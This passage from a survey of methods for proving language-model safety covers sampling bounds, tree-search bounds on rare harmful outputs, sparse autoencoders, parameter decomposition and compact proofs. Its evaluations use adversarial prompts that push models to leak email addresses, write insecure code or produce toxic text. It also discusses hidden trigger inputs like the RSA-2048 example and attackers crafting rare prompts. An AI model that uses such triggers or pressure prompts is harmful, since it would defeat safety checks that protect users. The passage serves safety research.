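The revised version covers five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of harmful output: revealing a real person's email address, continuing a program with insecure code, and finishing a sentence with toxic text. Each task has 300 prompts, which combine a request with a passage urging the model to comply. Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if q is certainly above 10%, and safe if q is certainly below 10%.

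| Model | Average probability of revealing an address | Risky prompts: addresses | Risky prompts: code | Risky prompts: toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% to 48.7% | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4% to 47.3% | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7% to 53.0% | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4% to 53.4% | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7% to 49.0% | 151 | 155 | 279 |

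The bounds for email addresses are narrow because there are few likely answers. The search needed only 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, compared with 236 to 264 for the sampler. The bounds for code are wider because code can continue in many more ways. With ε at 0.001, the bounds for Qwen3-4B on the code task were still 25 percentage points apart on average after about 1,160 passes, and 143 of the 300 prompts could not be classified as either risky or safe. Lowering ε to 0.0001 reduced the average gap to 15 points but took about five times as many passes. Refusals are also hard to bound tightly, because a model can phrase them in many ways, each very improbable. A model that varies the wording of its refusals is therefore harder to certify as safe than one that always gives the same harmless answer.

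Ordinary sampling still takes much less computation than BEAVER to rule out rare failures. The roughly 6,100 forward passes that BEAVER used at the lower tolerance would produce about 190 responses of 32 tokens. If none of those responses failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's bounds are certain, but on average they leave 15% of the probability unaccounted for. To prove a failure rate below one in a billion, the search would have to account for all but a billionth of the probability.

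The certainty also applies to only one set of sampling settings and depends on the judge's accuracy, which for toxic text means the accuracy of another neural network. The responses end after 16 or 32 tokens, whereas current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. For two reasoning models, Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning per prompt and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a bound on the answer after one chain is weak evidence about the prompt as a whole.

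### Lower limits on rare harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also search the tree for a single prompt, but they head straight for harmful responses. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. Each branch y then gets the score

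(b/length + similarity to the harmful direction, summed over the layers) × P(y),

where P(y) is the branch's probability and b is a constant that gives short branches a chance even if they do not look harmful yet. The search expands the branch with the highest score into its K most probable next tokens. When the judge flags a branch as harmful, the search closes it and adds its probability to a running total. Half of the budget goes into this, and the other half into extending the most promising branches one likely token at a time.

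The total is a sound lower bound on q because the flagged branches do not overlap and the model gives the exact probability of each. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the search finds less harm, and the bound is looser but still valid. The method assumes that once the judge has flagged the beginning of a response, no continuation can make it harmless. It also requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities.

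This lower limit is certain, so it has no confidence level. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues have to use random sampling and the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true q with probability at least 1 − α. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For α = 0.05 the upper end is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the 3/n from the rule of three, because the interval allows for errors on both sides.

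In one experiment, the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge flagged any response that contained one of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sampling with the same budget produced only about 11 responses, none of them harmful, which gave an upper limit of 28%. For a similar request to Llama 3.2 3B, the limits were 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 5%. In both cases, the limits are so far apart that the true probability is still practically unknown.

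The search is more useful for finding examples. In one case, it found an improbable token that was regularly among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful responses. Developers can train a model on such examples, but a lower limit on the probability of harm can never show that a model is safe. Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the search on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget per prompt, the search proved 12 or 13 code prompts risky, depending on the model, while BEAVER proved 18 or 19 risky. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER because it counts only prompts with a harm probability above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the search for much rarer harm.

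### Converting a transformer into an automaton

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) want to cover many inputs at once by replacing the transformer with a simpler machine, a weighted automaton. This machine has a finite number of states and a weight for each move between states when it reads a token. It computes the value of a text by multiplying the weights along each path through the states, then adding the products for all paths. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

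The conversion rewrites attention as running totals that can be updated token by token. It then fills a table with the transformer's output for every pair of a beginning and an ending, each up to a maximum length, and compresses the table into an automaton. The automaton reproduces that output, exactly or with a limited error, on every text up to that length.

So far, Agarwal and colleagues have developed the method only in theory, for transformers with a single layer, and have not tried it on a real one. The table needs a row for every possible beginning. Ten symbols and a maximum length of four require 11,111 rows, which is manageable, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 2.5 billion rows and as many columns even with a maximum length of two. They doubt that this exponential growth is specific to their construction.

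### One prompt and every prompt

These results differ most in the inputs they cover:

| Work | Inputs covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small changes to the numbers that represent words in one sentence | The label stays the same |
| Suresh and colleagues, single prompts | One prompt | Lower and upper limits on the probability of breaking a rule |
| Suresh and colleagues, sampled prompts | A distribution over 4,096 to 10,000 prompts | The share of prompts that BEAVER would find risky, with 95% confidence |
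| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | A lower limit on the probability of harm |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Every text up to a short length | An approximation of a one-layer transformer's output |

Suresh and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection to extend their results from single prompts to a distribution. BEAVER found 54 toxicity prompts risky for Qwen3-4B, so with 95% confidence it would find between 13.8% and 22.8% of the whole collection risky. The true share could be higher, because about a hundred of the 300 prompts remained undecided. The collection consists of 50 sentence openings, each combined with 100 different passages that pressure the model. At about four seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check all 5,000 in six hours and remove the sampling error, but the result would still cover only prompts built from those openings and passages.

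None of this work proves that a model will avoid a given act on every prompt. BEAVER can leave most of the tree unexplored because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. Once it has accounted for 90% of the total, the rest can add at most 0.1 to q. Checking some prompts puts no similar limit on the others. The next prompt might bring out the act every time, and an attacker can choose that prompt. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try every input, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts. A developer can weight prompts by how common they are, so that the weights add up to 1, but a rare trigger phrase then adds almost nothing to the overall failure rate, even if the model misbehaves every time the phrase appears.

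## Understanding every component of a model

If someone understood every part of a network and every interaction between the parts, and found no mechanism that leads to the forbidden behaviour, then no prompt could trigger it, because an attacker who chooses the prompt still can't change which mechanisms the network contains. Programmers reason this way about short programs. If no line of a program can delete a file, no input will make it delete one.

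Understanding a mechanism has already revealed failures that nobody had observed, though on a very small scale. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained a small transformer on Python code and traced how it determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model gives each opening bracket a signal, averages the signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Adding more text lowers this average, so the researchers expected the model to omit the second bracket at the end of a long nested list. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that error.

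### The case for complete understanding

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that developers should be able to tell before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He did not expect training to settle either question. In one of his examples, a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Testers cannot include the factors in a test because they do not know them, but the model might one day encounter them in the real world.

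Filan therefore wanted developers to base the check on facts about the network that they can establish before running it. He thought they should extract these facts with a trusted algorithm, and use another machine learning system only if they had already made that system transparent and verified it. He also hoped developers could train networks to be more transparent with little loss of performance.

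Leo Gao, who was first author on the bracket study, makes a broader case for this kind of understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model is scheming or behaving as it does for some other reason, and Gao compares looking inside to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed messages. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if developers know why it works. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability prefer partial understanding that is useful now, but Gao thinks many such methods will definitely break at some point.

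Gao concedes that complete understanding may turn out to be impossible. Every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker measures. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has room to improve and a way to measure its progress. It also means that no current explanation comes close to supporting a guarantee.

### From a network to a checked property

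The route to a guarantee has five steps, each with its own standard of success:

| Step | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Decompose the network into parts | The parts reproduce the network's output, and the network really uses them |
| Describe each part | The description predicts when the part matters and what it does, on new text too |
| Describe the interactions | The descriptions can run as a program in place of the network |
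| Show that nothing is left over | There is a limit on how much the unexplained part could change the output on any input in the set |
| Check the property | No combination of the described parts leads to the forbidden act |

Most research so far concerns the first two steps. A failure at any step breaks the argument, however good the others are.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are poor parts to start with, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. From a list of activations x, it computes

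f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The list f is much longer than x. Training pushes most of its entries to zero while keeping the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each entry of f is then a candidate feature, and researchers read the texts on which it is active to work out what it represents.

A crosscoder does this for several layers at once, so a feature that persists through the network is counted only once. A transcoder instead imitates an MLP's computation, using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

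How much these methods leave unexplained depends on what researchers measure. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders that explain 99.96% of the variance in the middle-layer activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. But a few enormous activations put nearly all of that variance along a single direction. If this direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. For Qwen that factor is about 890, so the autoencoders leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models they compared, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%. Handling the dominant direction separately cut the error by a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tried.

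Larger autoencoders do not solve the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 result for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which autoencoders of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. It also notes that published figures measure different things and are not interchangeable.

The effect on the model's performance is easier to interpret. When researchers at OpenAI replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

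The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from several starting points, and even with their correction, only 44% to 68% of the features in one run had a close match in another. This makes it hard to argue that the autoencoder has found the parts the network itself uses.

### Parameter decomposition

Another approach splits up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

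W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations, v, and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones, u. The pieces and a remainder, Δ, add up exactly to the original weights. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. Training is designed to keep the number of these pieces small, while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. An automated adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

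The requirement about combinations is strict because a looser one would let someone invent a separate piece for every training text, each producing the right output for its own text alone. These pieces would reproduce the training data perfectly, but we would learn nothing from them about how the network works.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They obtained 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 matter to any noticeable extent, and an average token needs 205. To measure what the decomposition captures, they ran the model without Δ and found the point in its original training at which it had performed equally well:

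| Pieces switched on | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|
| All of them | 82% |
| Those that matter for the token, and random fractions of the others | 27% |
| Only those that matter for the token | 8% to 12% |

The pieces that supposedly do not matter can still have a large effect. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the adversary had changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no change. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, meaning the altered model gave almost no probability to what the original would have written. The adversary changes the network and not the prompt, so this does not prove that some input could have the same effect, but it does mean that an inspector cannot simply ignore those pieces.

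The same problem appears in the explanations of particular predictions. In one case, 14 pieces were enough to predict a closing angle bracket when all the others were off, but the prediction failed completely once the adversary could switch others on. For a very similar prediction, an explanation built to withstand the adversary needed 162 pieces. These explanations also record only how strongly one piece affects another. Nobody can compute the model's output from them, so they still don't fully describe the interactions.

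In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls its approach "more-or-less ready" for use on larger models. So far, work on larger models has covered only parts of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one of the roughly 250 tables of weights in Qwen-3-8B. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey) saves computation by decomposing only what the network uses for chosen inputs and putting everything else into one catch-all component. This is sensible for studying a known behaviour, but a developer making a worst-case claim would need to inspect the catch-all component.

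### Weight-sparse transformers

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. Gao and colleagues do this by setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron has just a few connections. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero in most parts of the network.

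The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit that closes a quotation has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

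Even here, the understanding is partial. The explanation covers 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit leaves out 59 further neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained each by hand in about a day's work.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights picked at random. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

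| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori (2026) | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of Drori's model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Drori's model builds on the work of Gao and colleagues. It was trained on simple stories and combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, which sacrifices less capability than making the whole model sparse. The results clearly favour sparse training, especially since the zero weights need no explanation. But 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model failed the test, and a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

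Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in stronger systems.

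Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Even a perfect translation on such tasks would not show what else the ordinary model does.

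### Whether anyone understands a laptop

One critic, despite extensive training in computer science, admitted to not understanding even a laptop in the sense Filan had in mind. People designed laptops to be understandable, have written good teaching material about them and collectively understand them, whereas a neural network has none of these advantages. Filan replied that he was asking only for systems to be transparent to their developers, which he thought was possible for laptops. But the critic would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual logic gates.

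A guarantee does not require one person to understand every component of a model, which probably no one could do. Every part of a laptop has a specification, so someone who writes a web browser can rely on the processor's specification without knowing its circuits. A team could understand a network in the same way if it had a reliable description of each part. But a trained network comes without specifications, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

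Laptops also show how specifications can fail. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. It also keeps recently used data in a fast memory called the cache. Both features worked as intended, but the instructions run by mistake left traces in the cache, and a malicious program could use those traces to steal secrets. The designers had complete plans of their processors, yet the weakness went unnoticed for years.

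Filan's critic made a similar point about software, which has bugs even when its programmers wrote every line. Filan answered that once developers can describe how a module should behave for the system to be safe, they can train the module to fit that description better. If they train the modules separately, the remaining errors should be independent and would make the system perform worse rather than cause a catastrophe. This is plausible for accidental errors on ordinary inputs, but less convincing when an attacker is looking for the one input on which the errors add up.

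### The unexplained part

Bushnaq and colleagues defend leaving circuits out of an explanation when they affect the output only in extremely rare cases, because the explanation becomes much shorter and still predicts almost everything of interest. That is reasonable for most purposes, such as fixing bugs, but a worst-case guarantee must cover those rare cases.

The error figures for decompositions are averages, and rare features hardly affect an average. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a billion and accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations there. Missing it completely would raise an autoencoder's average error by only one ten-billionth, which nobody could detect next to an error of 12% or even 0.04%. The feature would still be active about a thousand times in a service that processes a trillion tokens.

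The autoencoder would probably never have had a chance to learn the feature, because the chance that such a feature appears even once in the 5 million tokens of text Delisle and Tan used is 0.5%. More data helps, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, autoencoders recover rare features less well than common ones.

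Parameter decomposition includes every weight, but it also relies on data to determine which pieces matter. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as active if its average importance is above one in a million. A piece that is essential on only one token in a billion would average a thousandth of that, so it would be among the roughly 29,000 pieces counted as inactive, or in the remainder Δ. These methods can therefore overlook a mechanism because the input that triggers it is missing from their data, even though the purpose of searching the model was to avoid having to find that input.

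Hubinger also pointed out that parts that each look harmless can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a model gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million, and 30 separate parts each raise the token's score by 0.5 when active. One active part multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.6, which looks negligible. All 30 together multiply them by e^15, or about 3.3 million, which raises the probability to 77%. If each part is active in one text in ten, independently of the others, all 30 are active together in one text in 10³⁰. No sample would ever contain such a text, but an attacker who knew about the parts could try to write one.

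Checking the parts in pairs would not reveal this, and there would be many pairs to check. Even the roughly 10,000 active pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model form about 50 million. Many of the connections may also have no purpose. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, points out that features affect one another through a list of activations too short to keep them all separate. Even with a perfect list of features, some connections between them would therefore be interference, which is useless or harmful to the model's performance. An inspector could not dismiss these connections as noise without showing that they never combine to produce dangerous behaviour.

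A commenter on Gao's post uses this problem to argue that full understanding is unattainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure in it invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good but unproven arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic partly because of self-repair. When researchers remove one component, others compensate, so an important component can look unimportant.

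A small average error does not show that an explanation covers everything the model does. Developers would need a limit on how much the unexplained part could change the output on any input in the set. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof about a model's performance, are one attempt to provide this limit.

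## Turning an explanation into a proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to show that it performs well without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test by judging an explanation on how much it shortens a proof about the model. The paper works out how the network would perform if the explanation were exactly right, then bounds how far the real network can depart from the explanation.

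Some proofs of a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, while proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. Between these extremes, running a perfect network on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. A proof based on an explanation has to guarantee more accuracy than these do for the same amount of computation.

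In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who led the research, tells Filan that he started out wanting proofs about networks and came to see the method mainly as a way to measure explanations. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the values of the parts of the network it leaves out with averages, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits. An explanation that consists of the entire network passes this test perfectly, but it explains nothing and would not shorten a proof. A proof must also allow for the most damaging values the omitted parts could take, rather than their averages.

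### The two parts of a compact proof

The first part is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights M

C(M) ≤ the average accuracy of the network with weights M.

Running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed lower limit on that network's accuracy. The full proof consists of Q and a record of the run. People use their explanation of the network to design C, but Q holds for all weights, even those the explanation doesn't fit. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a limit that is low but still valid.

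Q is much shorter than even the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They do not count the time people spend studying the network, because nobody has to repeat that work to check the proof.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

The main example is a tiny transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Each number is a separate token, so the network has to learn from examples that 50 is larger than 49.

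With K numbers and a vocabulary of v tokens, there are vᴷ possible inputs. For v = 64 and K = 4, this is about 16.8 million, and a computer can run the model on all of them in a minute or so. For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶, and running the model on all of them would take roughly 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

In the trained networks, the attention head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 for each step in size, regardless of the last number in the list. Attention exponentiates these scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the one just below it. In the list 12, 47, 50, 3, the head gives about 98% of its weight to 50 and 2% to 47. The head's output matrix then copies whatever number the head attends to, by raising that number's output score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only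 one list in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues use the way attention combines the numbers. The right answer's lead over any wrong answer is

(1/Z) × the sum, over the numbers in the list, of eᵃ(d + s),

where a is a number's attention score, d is what copying that number adds to the lead, s is what the direct path adds, and Z is the total of the exponentials. Since Z is positive, the network is right whenever the sum is positive for every wrong answer. Each number has its own term in the sum. Apart from small effects of order, the sum for 12, 47, 50, 3 is therefore halfway between the sums for 12, 12, 50, 3 and 47, 47, 50, 3. If the network gets both of those lists right, it must also get 12, 47, 50, 3 right.

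The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It is called the cubic proof because there are at most 64³ such combinations. For each combination, it assumes the worst possible order. It relies on only one insight about the network, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because it counts a list as wrong if any of the simpler lists might fail.

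Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. A number four steps below the largest gets less than 1% as much attention, so it hardly matters which number it is. The proofs can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers and assume that each affects the output as badly as the worst of them. They also bound the direct path separately from the attention head.

Bounds computed separately for each part can be very loose, like the intervals in formal verification, because they ignore what the parts have in common. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding the two. Without this step, the accuracy guaranteed by the basic proof of this kind falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

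The shortest proofs also simplify the attention scores. The scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four tables of weights. A single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for nearly all of this table. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next pattern. A proof can calculate the main pattern exactly and bound the rest.

| Proof | Insight used | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
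|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The head attends to one number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Much smaller numbers hardly matter | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | One pattern explains the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying out the leftover | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

These figures are averages over 151 networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The last two proofs save no computation on such a small network, but the computation they need grows more slowly as networks get larger. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs.

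They also trained 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed accuracy of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively. This is the strongest result in the paper because it covers about 10³⁶ inputs, far too many to test individually.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs used more understanding but guaranteed less accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observation. The count is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. For proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning those with a more dominant main attention pattern.

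### Structureless error

The guarantee drops so sharply because the explanation leaves out part of what determines the attention scores. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the four tables behind those scores, the remaining numbers looked random. They call the resulting error structureless because it has no known pattern that would make it easier to bound.

In one network they examined closely, this leftover changes the difference between any two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a step of one in size is worth about 7, so the leftover is nearly harmless. To find the figure of 1.85, however, one has to multiply out the four tables, and the shortest proofs are supposed to avoid that work. Cheaper methods give much higher limits:

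| Method | Limit on the leftover | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the tables and check every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out the tables and use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four tables | 43 | 6 |
| Combine limits on the rows of each table | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the sums of squares of each table's entries | 2,732 | 390 |

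A matrix's largest singular value is the maximum factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The last limit in the table is useless because the numbers are never more than 63 steps apart anyway.

Random errors mostly cancel out. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically about 100 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10,000. It also has to allow for the next layer amplifying exactly this worst combination, so the overestimates multiply. If each of ten layers makes the limit 100 times too high, the final limit is 10²⁰ times too high. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the real errors stay small.

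Gross told Filan that multiplying out the tables would be feasible even for a large model. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions between the tables in most networks. A proof has to deal with all the ways these functions might interact, which can take as much work as running the model on every input.

It would also be risky to assume that the leftover is random. When Gross and colleagues replaced it with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is four standard deviations higher, so the leftover had some structure. They suspect that the errors are greater for larger numbers because noise does less harm there. Proposed remedies include training the network further to suppress the leftover and replacing strict proof with heuristic estimates of how such errors behave.

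### Proofs that expose a gap in an explanation

The next studies used compact proofs to test explanations that other researchers had already given. One well-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers had described the algorithm that small networks use for this, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the MLP remained a black box. One earlier team had run the MLP on every input and recorded what it did. This description was correct but no shorter than a full record of the MLP's behaviour.

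Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the network adds them up. With this explanation, the computation needed for the proof for the MLP is roughly proportional to the number of its weights plus the number of inputs, rather than to their product. The bounds are still fairly loose. According to Gross, this is because some rectangles are too large and others too small, and nobody understands why the errors cancel as well as they do.

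Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn more general operations of this kind, such as combining rotations and reflections. They found that earlier papers claiming to understand these networks had missed much of the internal structure. Their explanation led to useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation, which a researcher who looked only at a few successful examples could easily have missed.

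### What crosscoders leave out

In all this work, people had to design a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which represents a network's activations at many layers with a single set of features.

The proof starts from the crosscoder's features for each input and calculates the loss they imply at the last layer. It then has to limit the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them. Let εₗ be the limit at layer l, and suppose that layer l can enlarge a difference by at most a factor A. Then

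εₗ ≤ A · εₗ₋₁ + the new error at layer l.

The new error is the difference between the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer l and what layer l would compute from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the previous layer. Computing this error for every input would take at least as much computation as running the network on every input. The proof therefore uses the effect of each feature on its own, plus an upper bound on how much the features affect one another.

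Features affect one another because of the nonlinear functions. If one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Taken separately, the features would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as the only one that matters and counts the others as error. Each of the others adds an error proportional to its contribution to the neuron times the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. The paper calls this the interaction metric, and it measures how much of the computation a list of separate features misses.

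In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this error is large. The strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

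With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron in one middle layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it preserved with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. The penalty improved how much single features can explain, but it did not produce a useful proof about the whole model, because the bounds are meaningful for a single MLP layer but become vacuous over the full network. If each layer can double a difference, 80 layers can multiply an early error by about 10²⁴.

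### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Neural network verifiers offer another way to check an explanation. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every input in a region. They place the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. They start with the full network and remove one component at a time, restoring it if the proof fails.

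For comparison, they also found circuits by the usual method of testing sample inputs, then checked whether these circuits held over the same regions:

| Task | Sampled circuits that held | Average size: sampled, proven | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 17 minutes |
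| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits hold in every case by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the sampled ones took less than a second to find. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit still works when the rest of the network takes any activations it could have within a region, instead of fixed values. Between a third and two thirds of the circuits found with fixed values passed this check.

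These are proofs about an explanation, which the earlier work on circuits lacked. They cover only small vision networks and small changes to chosen pictures. They show only that the circuit is sufficient within that range of changes, and someone still has to work out what the circuit does.

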